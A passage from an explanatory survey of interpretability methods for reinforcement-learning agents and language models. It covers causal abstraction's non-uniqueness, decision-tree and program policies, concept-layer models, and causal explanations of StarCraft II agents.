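XOR is an extreme case because, apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs, so an experimenter has few different swaps for telling two accounts apart. As Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more functions at once, up to about four, the number of valid accounts fell. But it rose with the size of the network. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten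 zeros from ones. They acknowledge that these are toy models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks should show why.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more general problem. Networks often spread a piece of information over many units, so before swapping anything, researchers translate a layer's activations into new coordinates with a reversible map, usually a linear one such as a rotation. The paper proves that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

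The assumption about information explains much of the result. If a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can recover it, compute whatever the algorithm needs, and convert the answer into activations that give the right output. In that case, the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With non-linear maps, a simple algorithm for this task matched language models perfectly on held-out sentences, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Allowing only linear maps therefore avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks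 store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive view of computation, almost any physical system implements almost any program. The theorem shows that causal requirements don't block this conclusion if the choice of translation is unrestricted, although philosophers had presumed they would. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation but argues that others are needed. It also objects that the standard is all or nothing, although Geiger and colleagues define an approximate version with degrees of faithfulness.

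Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and it is reasonable for someone who only wants to redirect an agent in familiar levels. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what the agent will do in new levels, where two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree.

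Sutter and colleagues' theorem is less of a problem for the chess and Sokoban results than for a search with unrestricted maps. Jenner and colleagues swapped the activations of whole squares without applying a map to them, and claimed only that the network uses information about later moves, not that it follows a particular algorithm. Bush and colleagues used linear probes, and the path channels need no map.

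In Sokoban, more than one mechanism can still fit the same experimental results. Bush and colleagues saw bad plans give way to better ones, and thought the agent was evaluating them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not choose between plans by comparing their values. Both groups had shown that rewriting the plan redirects the agent, which fits either view. The weights show more specifically that routes compete through channels that suppress each other, but the strength of a route's activation doesn't reflect its length. A shorter route tends to win because the kernels finish building it first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

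## Decision trees and programs as policies

Researchers had to work out the Sokoban agent's algorithm from its weights, and they could not interpret all of it. A policy that is a decision tree or a short program is the strongest form of built-in explanation, because people can read its algorithm directly.

### Following a tree by hand

Every path through a decision tree ends at a leaf, which holds an action. A made-up tree for a car following another car first tests the gap between them. Each of the two resulting branches then tests the speed, which gives four leaves.

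| Gap | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | Over 10 mph | Brake |
| Under 20 m | 10 mph or less | Coast |
| 20 m or more | Over 50 mph | Coast |
| 20 m or more | 50 mph or less | Accelerate |

The car brakes when the gap is 15 metres and the speed is 30 mph. To see what it would have done with a gap of 25 metres, a reader follows the other side of the top branch to "accelerate". With the gap still at 15 metres, the car would coast at 8 mph and still brake at 45 mph. The colour of the car ahead has no effect, because no branch tests it.

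These are exact input effects. They also hold for inputs that never came up in training, since the rules assign an action to every pair of numbers. A single leaf covers a range of inputs, so a reader can make general claims without testing each case. For example, changing both numbers by less than 5 can't stop this car from braking, because the nearest leaf with a different action begins at a gap of 20 metres. The internal mechanism is just as plain, since the two comparisons are the whole computation.

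The tree doesn't establish that braking at 15 metres prevents a crash. That depends on the brakes, the road and the other driver.

### Copying a network into a tree

Good trees are hard to find. A tiny change to a threshold usually changes no action at all, so ordinary gradient methods have nothing to follow. *SPOT* (2025) notes that finding even a near-optimal tree is generally NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. It is easier to copy a network that already plays well. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm for this called VIPER, which Delfosse and colleagues later used for their Pong agent. It works as follows:

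1. Let the network play, and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Weight each state by how costly a mistake there could be, and draw a training set in which heavier states appear more often.
3. Fit a tree that predicts the network's action from the state.
4. Let the tree play, and run the network on the states that the tree reaches to get the right action for each.
5. Add these examples to the data and go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

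Step 4 matters because an early tree makes mistakes and reaches states that the network would have avoided. The network's games contain no examples of how to recover from those states.

The weight in step 2 is the difference between the value of the state and the value of the worst action there:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the ball in Pong is far away, the state is worth 0.90 and the worst action is worth 0.89. The weight is the difference, 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the state is still worth 0.90 but the worst action is worth −0.10, the weight is 1 and this state is 100 times as likely as the first to enter the training set.

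Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting how often a policy agrees with the expert isn't enough. In a chain of states, a policy that always goes left matches the expert at every step but one, where it misses the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the expert almost everywhere, yet reaches a different exit and earns nearly the full reward. The weights also make the trees smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes (branches and leaves) to play Atari Pong perfectly, while an older algorithm without the weights needed 7,967. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not give the best available trade-off between size and performance.

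| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Toy Pong, with a wall for an opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole, balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

### What the proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. For Atari Pong, they took five random states and calculated how far the inputs could shift before the action changed. The distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took less than three seconds to compute. A tool for checking neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

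For toy Pong, the researchers tried to prove that the tree never loses. They wrote the tree and the motion of the ball and paddle as linear inequalities, then had a solver search for a starting position in the top half of the screen from which the ball would fail to come back up within 40 steps. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it. The tree had scored perfectly in its test games, which had not exposed this fault. The researchers fixed it by adding a branch at the top of the tree, and found that a slightly longer paddle would also fix it. With either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum.

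This proof is about environment causation, since it shows that the tree's moves keep the ball in play. It required a complete description of how the game works, in addition to the tree itself. Bastani and colleagues had no such description for Atari Pong, so they could check only input effects in that game.

The cart-pole proof is weaker than the perfect score suggests, because it covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. An attempt to prove that a similar tree would bring the pole to rest upright revealed that neither the tree nor the network did so. Both had learned only to keep the pole from falling, which was all the reward required.

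### Fidelity and faithfulness

Using a copied tree to explain the original network is risky. The losing position in toy Pong was a fault in the tree, and Bastani and colleagues report that the original network did not have it. Someone who read the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that the network shared this fault. The network may have had other faults, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of checking.

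High fidelity would not solve this problem, because researchers normally measure it on states that come up in play, where policies that use different inputs can act alike, as the arrow and mileage policies did. For example, the Atari Pong tree's inputs were the position and velocity of the ball and the position and recent motion of its own paddle, so it could not have used the opponent's paddle. The tree copied a deep Q-network that took the whole screen as input. Delfosse and colleagues later found that such networks play badly when the opponent is hidden. Bastani and colleagues' network may well have had the same weakness, but studying the tree could not have revealed it.

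To test whether a tree is faithful to a network, an experimenter has to apply the same intervention to both, such as freezing the opponent in Pong, and compare the results. If the tree and the network respond differently, the tree does not accurately represent the network, even if they agree in every ordinary game.

### Programs that drive

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, copied a network that drives in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, into a program instead of a tree. A person first supplies a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. The search tries programs similar to its current one, tunes their constants to match the network's actions, and lets the best one drive. As in VIPER, it then adds the states the program reached, and the network's actions in them, to the data it uses for matching. Without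 the sketch or the added states, 12 hours of searching produced no program that could complete a lap.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. It received readings from 29 sensors but used only two, the car's position across the track and its engine speed (rpm):

If −0.001 < position < 0.001, target = 0.44. Otherwise, target = 0.40.

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − rpm) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − rpm) + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)

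The formula is a standard engineering controller that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the latest change. Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.42. When the car is almost perfectly centred on the track, the output is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.08, so the program speeds up. Anywhere else, the target is below 0.42 and the output is about −0.08, so the program eases off.

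That rule made little difference to the result, although it looks important in the program. On the same track, a version of the search that allowed no "if" statements produced a program with a lap time of 1:01.60, compared with 1:01.56 for the program with the rule. A reader can see exactly what a branch does, but finding out how much the car's success depends on it takes an experiment in the environment.

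The network was faster, lapping the easier track in 54 seconds and the harder one in 1:50, while the programs took 1:02 and 2:39. But on four tracks that neither had trained on, the network crashed every time and the programs always finished. Verma and colleagues thought the programs did better there because the restrictions in the sketch made them drive more smoothly.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better simply because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to speed. Thirteen networks learned to complete the easier training track. Of these, about 10 also finished one of its two unseen tracks, and about 9 finished the other. All four networks that learned the harder track finished both of its unseen tracks.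 Many training runs never produced a network that could complete its own training track, so the method is less reliable than these figures suggest. Still, when a readable policy performs better on new tracks, its readability isn't necessarily the reason.

### Equally good trees

When two inputs go together, a tree can split on either. Suppose a tree learns to copy a human driver from 100 recorded moments, and the driver brakes in 50 of them. The dashboard light is on in exactly those 50. A pedestrian is present in the same 50, but the car's detector misses two. Standard tree-building methods choose the split that leaves the purest groups, often using this measure of impurity:

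impurity = 1 − (share braking)² − (share not braking)²

Splitting on the light gives two pure groups, with an impurity of 0. Splitting on the pedestrian gives a pure group of 48 and a group of 52 that includes two braking moments. The second group has an impurity of 0.074, so the average over all 100 moments is 0.038. The method therefore splits on the light. With a perfect detector the two splits would tie, and the choice would depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the inputs. Neither result depends on whether the light or the pedestrian makes braking wise.

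VIPER partly protects against this mistake if the network it copies brakes for pedestrians. A tree that relied on the light would fail to brake while driving, and VIPER would then collect examples with a pedestrian, no light and the label "brake". But it doesn't help if the proxy keeps working during play. In Pong, the opponent's paddle stays level with the ball however well the agent plays, so the agent's mistakes don't produce examples where the paddle and ball are at different heights.

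### Trees and programs learned directly

Copying a network into a tree can also lose much of the network's skill, particularly when the tree has to be small. SYMPOL, the method introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), instead trains a tree directly with PPO, the algorithm used to train many of the deep agents in earlier experiments. The tree makes yes-or-no decisions when it plays, but the gradient calculation treats each one as a smooth slope so that the gradient is usable. A neural network estimates the value of states during training and is not used afterwards.

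They compared SYMPOL with a simplified version of VIPER and with an ordinary network. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Copied tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| LavaGap, 7 × 7 grid | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

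SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after redundant branches were removed, compared with 292 for the copied trees. SYMPOL's trees did best where the inputs are categories, as in the grid worlds. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, a tree of this size performed far worse than the network.

The most useful result for questions about causes comes from DistShift, a grid world with a goal in the top right corner and lava along the way. SYMPOL solved it every time, but its tree contained nothing about the goal. The agent kept an empty square on its left, which amounted to following the wall, and it avoided lava. Marton and colleagues predicted that it would fail if the layout changed. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it on random layouts, its new tree included a test for the goal, and the agent reached the goal.

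Researchers discovered the same kind of fault in CoinRun by moving the coin, whereas here they could find it by reading the policy. DistShift is an easy case, since the agent sees only a 3 × 3 view and the game's designers built it to expose such faults. The networks that Marton and colleagues trained failed in the same way, so readability made the fault easier to find but did not prevent it.

Programs can learn from reward too. Earlier methods trained a blend of many candidate programs and extracted the most probable one at the end, which could throw away branches that the blend had relied on. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, add a penalty during training that gradually pushes the blend towards a single program. If H is the entropy of the blend, which measures how widely the probability is spread, then

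share of probability discarded ≤ 1 − e^(−H)

With H at 0.05, extraction discards at most 4.9%. One program that they found for CartPole achieves the maximum score with a single line:

if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0, push left; otherwise push right

Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. When x, v and ω are zero, the push changes from right to left as θ falls below about −0.024. That threshold moves whenever x, v or ω changes, so the line is short but harder to work through mentally than a tree. The size of a weight also doesn't measure its input's importance, because the four inputs have different units.

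In Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues' *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the policy in Python, receives a record of how the program played, and revises it. For Pong, an early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and scored −8. The next version aimed for where the ball would be:

target = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical velocity

The program moves the paddle if it is more than 4 pixels from the target. It scored 18. Anyone can see from the code that the program never uses the opponent's position, so there is no need to test this by freezing or hiding the opponent.

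### How large a tree can a person read?

VIPER's Pong trees had a maximum depth of 16, so explaining one move takes at most 16 comparisons. Predicting how the agent will play in general is much harder, because a tree with 769 nodes has 384 branches and 385 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says of VIPER that a computer can always produce the rules behind an action, but people can't carry out a deep tree's computation themselves. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its scheduling programs to a depth of 4 for the same reason, although deeper programs can perform better.

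Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to measure readability without human readers. They rewrote each policy as plain Python with every operation spelled out, then used the time needed to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can rank policies differently. Trees tend to run quickly because each decision uses only one path, but a large tree can take up more space than a small neural network.

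They applied these measures to about 40,000 policies copied from networks. No type of policy was best everywhere. A small network had the best trade-off between score and readability in LunarLander, and a tree had the best in Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, where the input has 180 numbers. The measures agree broadly with earlier studies of human readers, but they don't account for what the inputs mean, so a branch that tests "distance to the ball" would count the same as one that tests an unnamed number.

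Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with large trees and cut them down. Their best method removes the branches that the agent visits least, lets the smaller tree play, and restores any branch whose loss hurts the score too much. This check is necessary because a rarely used branch may handle an emergency. Before pruning, the trees had up to 1,024 leaves and these average scores:

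| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The LunarLander tree beat the network it had copied, possibly because the network had overfitted. It also did far better than SYMPOL's tree of about 50 nodes, though the two studies trained and tested their agents differently. In the continuous version of LunarLander, pruning a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 reduced the average score from 237 to 206, but scores varied so widely between games that this difference is uncertain. In CartPole, six leaves were enough. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understood the pruned trees any better.

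Readable policies often match deep networks on simple control tasks, but on simulated robots, trees have to be very large to come close. Ahmed and colleagues' programs for HalfCheetah use 14 readable quantities, such as body angle and forward speed, but combine them with 84 fitted weights. On Atari, their programs beat PPO agents trained for 20 million steps in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lost to them in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. These results are for the best single game in each run. The Atari programs also started from a list of objects rather than the screen, so they avoided the part of the problem that is hardest to make readable.

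### Named concepts, and language models

A readable rule is clear only if its variables are named accurately. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues discuss concept leakage, where a learned variable carries information not covered by its label. Their example is a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing the variable affects the output exactly as one would expect from the explanation, but a reader would wrongly think that only sports had mattered.

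Leakage makes an explanation wrong about the model itself. It was unlikely in the Pong agent built from named concepts, because fixed formulas computed the agent's distances and speeds. That agent relied on a proxy, but the proxy's label was correct.

Language models have no such formulas for most of the ideas they use, so they have to learn their concepts. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to pass its predictions through a layer of named concepts. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The score for each possible next token y is a sum:

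score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts do not account for. Suppose the score for "goal" is 2.5, made up of 2.0 from sports, −0.5 from politics and 1.0 from the remainder. Removing the sports contribution lowers the score to exactly 0.5. The explanation predicts this perfectly because the model computes its scores with the same sum.

Madsen and colleagues require three conditions beyond agreement and validity before a model counts as inherently interpretable. The variables in the explanation must be used to compute the output, be labelled accurately, and together account for enough of the prediction. The last condition excludes a model whose predictions depend almost entirely on what the explanation leaves out.

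Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The researchers also trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer to estimate its effect more directly. The layer made the models slightly worse, but the difference did not grow with model size. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

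The readable part of Steerling-8B is much smaller than that of a decision tree. An ordinary transformer computes how active each concept is before the model adds up the concepts' contributions to a score. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A reader can learn that "sports" raised the score for "goal" by 2.0, but not how the transformer computed the activation of "sports" from the text.

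## StarCraft II: explanations drawn from a causal model of the game

A short decision tree shows which numbers an agent compares before it acts, but not why the action works. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains soldiers and attacks an enemy base, and a building may not help until several minutes later. To explain such choices, some researchers have modeled the game's causes and effects and drawn their explanations from the model.

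### Answers from a graph

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, introduced the action influence model. This is a graph of game variables in which every arrow belongs to an action. Their simplified StarCraft II has four actions and nine variables, and the graph includes these links:

| Action | Causes | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Workers | Supply depots |
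| Train a marine | Supply depots, barracks | Allied units |
| Attack | Allied units | Enemy units destroyed, enemy buildings destroyed |

Each link has an equation. For example, the equation for training a marine predicts the number of allied units from the numbers of depots and barracks. While the agent learns to play, a program stores what happened after each action and uses regression to fit the equations for that action.

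The method answers "why did the agent build a supply depot?" by following the causal model's arrows from depots to the variables that bring reward. It keeps the first variable on the path, the last one before the reward variables, and the reward variables themselves. The resulting explanation is that more depots lead to more allied units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings.

A "why not" answer compares two states. Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 allied units, and it builds a depot. To explain why it didn't build barracks, the method works out a state in which barracks would be the better choice, here the same state with 3 depots, and keeps only the difference. The resulting explanation is that the agent built a depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The 3 comes from the causal model's estimate of good play.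 Madumal and colleagues did not test whether the agent would build barracks if it had 3 depots.

They tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. They compared each variable's current value with the value its equation predicted, and chose the action with the largest gap. If the equations predicted a rise from 1 depot to 3 but only from 22 units to 23, they would predict that the agent builds a depot. With linear equations, this was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. Across five other tasks, the best equations scored between 56.9% and 86.0%. The test assumes that the agent always takes the action with the largest effect. It also provides little evidence about whether the arrows in the causal model are right, since an equation can predict well from a variable that is only correlated with the outcome.

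### What people learned

Madumal and colleagues also tested the explanations on 120 people, in four groups of 30. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of an agent playing. One group received no explanations. The other three could ask "why" and "why not" questions. Of these, one group received causal explanations, one received more detailed causal explanations, and one received an older kind, in which the action is explained only by a variable it is likely to increase. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

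| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Named variable | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8. The group with causal explanations did significantly better than the group with no explanations (p = 0.006) and the group with named variables (p = 0.034). The group with the detailed version did not differ significantly from any of the others. People rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the named-variable ones, but not significantly better for understanding. None of the explanations significantly affected trust in the agent.

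The explanations helped people predict this agent, but perhaps by teaching them how the game works. Anyone who learns that marines require depots and barracks can better predict an agent that plays sensibly, whatever its reasons for acting. Previous experience with StarCraft II did not measurably affect the scores, possibly because the simplified game differs from the usual one.

### Two agents with the same explanation

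Madumal and colleagues drew the causal graph by hand, and their program learned only the equations relating its variables. Saulières identifies the hand-drawn graph as the method's shortcoming, but a more basic problem would remain even if every arrow in the graph were correct.

Suppose one agent builds a depot when its army is about to reach the size limit set by its depots. A second agent builds one every two minutes, because in training that schedule kept pace with its army. When both agents build a depot in the same situation, the method gives the same "why" answer for both, because it computes the answer from the graph, the current values and the action. The answer correctly describes what depots do in the game, but not why the second agent builds them. If that agent's army grew unusually slowly, it would keep building depots it didn't need, and the explanation would still be that it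 built them to get more units.

The explanations also assume that the agent's goal is the one set by the reward. Explanations based on a similar graph for CoinRun would describe each step to the right as an attempt to reach the coin, even for an agent that runs straight past it.

Madumal and colleagues recognised part of this problem. Their follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), states that the equations model the environment rather than the policy, and therefore explain why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. The new method adds a small decision tree that imitates the agent. The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the equations did in all six tasks, without any knowledge of how the games work:

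| Task | Best causal equations | Small policy tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

But the method then uses the graph to filter the variables the tree used. In one example, the tree reaches "build a supply depot" by testing the number of allied units (4) and the number of barracks (1). The final explanation includes only the units, because barracks are not on the graph's path from depots to reward. The filter therefore removes variables that are irrelevant in the game, even if the tree used them. If an agent relied on the clock as a proxy, the filter would remove the clock too, and the explanation would no longer reveal the proxy.

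The follow-up also names a later action that the present one makes possible, such as training marines in order to attack. In a study, 90 people each saw three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each, and made four predictions per scenario. In the third scenario, they chose their own next action to help the agent. The table shows how often they were right.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Causal, with tree and later action |
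|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The original causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation only in the first scenario (p = 0.019), and that test treated each person's four answers as separate observations. A test on each person's score gave p = 0.056. The new explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but beat the original ones significantly only in the third. In that scenario, the new explanations named the action the agent was preparing for, which may have nearly given people the answer.

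### Learning the arrows from play

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, replaced the hand-drawn arrows with learned ones. Their program takes the current state variables and the action as inputs and the next values of the state variables as outputs. It draws an arrow from input u to output v if u still helps to predict v given all the other inputs:

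P(v | all inputs) ≠ P(v | all inputs except u)

The condition matters because an agent's habits create correlations. If an agent usually builds depots late in the game, time and the number of depots rise together. Once the prediction accounts for the action and the current number of depots, time adds no information, so the causal model has no arrow from time to depots. When Yu and colleagues left out this step and relied on attention weights alone, in one explanation the number of depots grew naturally with time.

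In an artificial environment with misleading correlations, the full method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 97.0% for a separate search for each action and 90.0% for attention alone. Yu and colleagues prove that the test finds the right causal links if the state includes every variable that matters, the next values are independent of one another given the inputs, and no causal influences cancel out exactly. For StarCraft II, they reduced hundreds of variables to six by hand, so people still made part of the causal model.

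Yu and colleagues used a StarCraft II task in which the agent has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible. In one explanation, the agent builds supply depots, increasing their number from 7 to 11. The number of barracks then rises from 1 to 3 and later to 6, and after four steps the number of marines has risen from 0 to 6. The agent took other actions along the way, so the six marines are not simply the effect of building depots. Measuring that effect requires a second run in which the agent does something else first. They define a contrastive explanation that simulates such a run with the learned model.

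The learned graph had no arrow from workers to money, although human players know that more workers bring in more minerals. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had rarely tried building more workers, so the data contained too little evidence of the link. In LunarLander, the program similarly found no causes for the lander coming to rest. The missing arrows show a lack of data about the environment, so they don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that coming to rest was not an important consideration in the agent's policy. An agent could aim to come to rest without producing data varied enough to reveal what brings it about.

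For the marine task, the agent learned partly from games simulated with the same causal model. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intentions. This training does make a connection between the causal model and the policy more likely, but the policy is a separate neural network, which could learn a proxy from simulated games as easily as from real ones. Yu and colleagues did not look for the causal chain inside the network, although other researchers have looked for plans inside the network of a Sokoban agent.

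### Gradients of a dynamics model

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, combine a survey with several experiments, one of which produces what they call causal explanations. They train a neural network f to predict the next state from the current state s and action a. The importance of feature i is then

importance = average of |∂f(s, a) / ∂sᵢ|

The policy affects the result of this formula only through the states and actions in the data. Suppose a cart's next position is its present position plus 0.02 times its velocity. The derivative is 1 for position and 0.02 for velocity, mainly because a cart stays close to where it was a moment ago. Given the same states and actions, an agent that ignored position would get the same scores as an agent that used only position.

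The pole's angle scored highest in CartPole, and the horizontal position scored highest in LunarLander. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues say these rankings match what people know about the physics. They also found that the scores varied less between similar states than random scores did, by 96% in CartPole and 68% in LunarLander.

The only baseline was random attribution, which is very weak. The paper reports variances of 0.076 and 0.074 for it, close to the 1/12 (about 0.083) expected for numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Any fixed list of scores, however wrong, would have zero variance and beat both the random scores and the gradients.

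Two main assumptions would justify calling the gradients causal. One is that there are no hidden common causes. The survey gives the example of doctors who treat the most severe cases aggressively but whose records leave out severity. Suppose half the patients are severe cases. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 40% for them and from 80% to 90% for everyone else, and doctors treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of the others. In the records, 45% of treated patients recover, compared with 74% of untreated ones, so a model fitted to these records would make the treatment look harmful. In fact, 65% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, compared with 50% if no one were.

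If an agent chooses its actions only from the recorded state, this problem doesn't affect those actions, but state variables can still share a hidden cause. In StarCraft II, an unseen enemy army might kill some workers now and some marines a moment later. A model that omits the army could then wrongly attribute the loss of marines to the loss of workers.

The other assumption is that the data contain enough varied actions and states. If a lander always fires its engine when it falls fast and never otherwise, no method can separate the effect of the engine from the effect of the speed. Accurate predictions in ordinary play don't show that a model has separated them correctly, because models that divide the effect differently between engine and speed can predict equally well.

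CartPole's four numbers describe the system completely, and an agent in training tries many actions, so it may be fair to call the gradients there causal. But those gradients describe the physics of the next fraction of a second, not the agent's decisions. The network predicted the next state almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.9997 and 0.994. The survey recommends the stricter check of testing causal models on interventions held back from training.

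### When an agent must have learned the causes

Researchers can build a causal model of a game without knowing whether the agent has learned a similar one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that some agents must have learned one. If an agent does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be reconstructed from the agent's choices.

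The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs 1 point and getting wet costs 2, so it is worth carrying one when the chance of rain is above ½. Rain normally has a probability p, which the agent has learned but an observer doesn't know. The observer tells the agent that someone will force it to rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now q + (1 − q)p. As q rises, an optimal agent starts carrying the umbrella when this reaches ½, so

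p = (½ − q) / (1 − q)

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.2. The same approach reveals causal structure. If the agent's choice changes when someone forces the air pressure down, but not when they force the barometer needle down, then pressure causes rain and the needle doesn't. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these tests recover every link and probability among the variables that affect the reward, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's expected reward is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to δ, and the tests may miss weak links.

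The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent does well under every local change to the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable or shifting it by a constant, and under every random mixture of these changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. An agent that does equally well without being told also qualifies.
- Some changes to the environment alter the best policy.
- The agent's action doesn't affect its reward by way of the environment, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

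Even then, it holds only for almost all environments, because finely balanced exceptions exist. The last condition rules out StarCraft II, Pong and nearly every other game, since a player's moves change what happens next.

The theorem shows what an observer could work out from the agent's choices across all the changes. It does not show whether the network stores a causal model in one place or uses it to choose actions.

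The Pong agents that failed when their opponent stopped following the ball don't meet the first condition, so the theorem doesn't show that they learned a causal model. They may still have learned part of one, as Richens and Everitt expect of agents that can handle fewer changes. For example, a Pong agent could have learned how its paddle returns the ball and still misjudge where the ball is. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any known change, so an agent that fails under a known change either lacks such a model or doesn't use it properly. Nobody told the Pong agents about the change they faced, so their failure is weaker evidence of either problem.

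*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes the hand-drawn graph behind its StarCraft II explanations as capturing causal relationships in the agent's knowledge of the world. Good scores in the ordinary game don't support that description, but good play across many altered versions would support it better. An observer could then try to recover the graph from the agent's choices instead of drawing it by hand.

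Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves tools. It also gives an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge from these agents' policies. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows which change has occurred. The agent sees only its own history, so anything it knows about its current environment must be in its memory.

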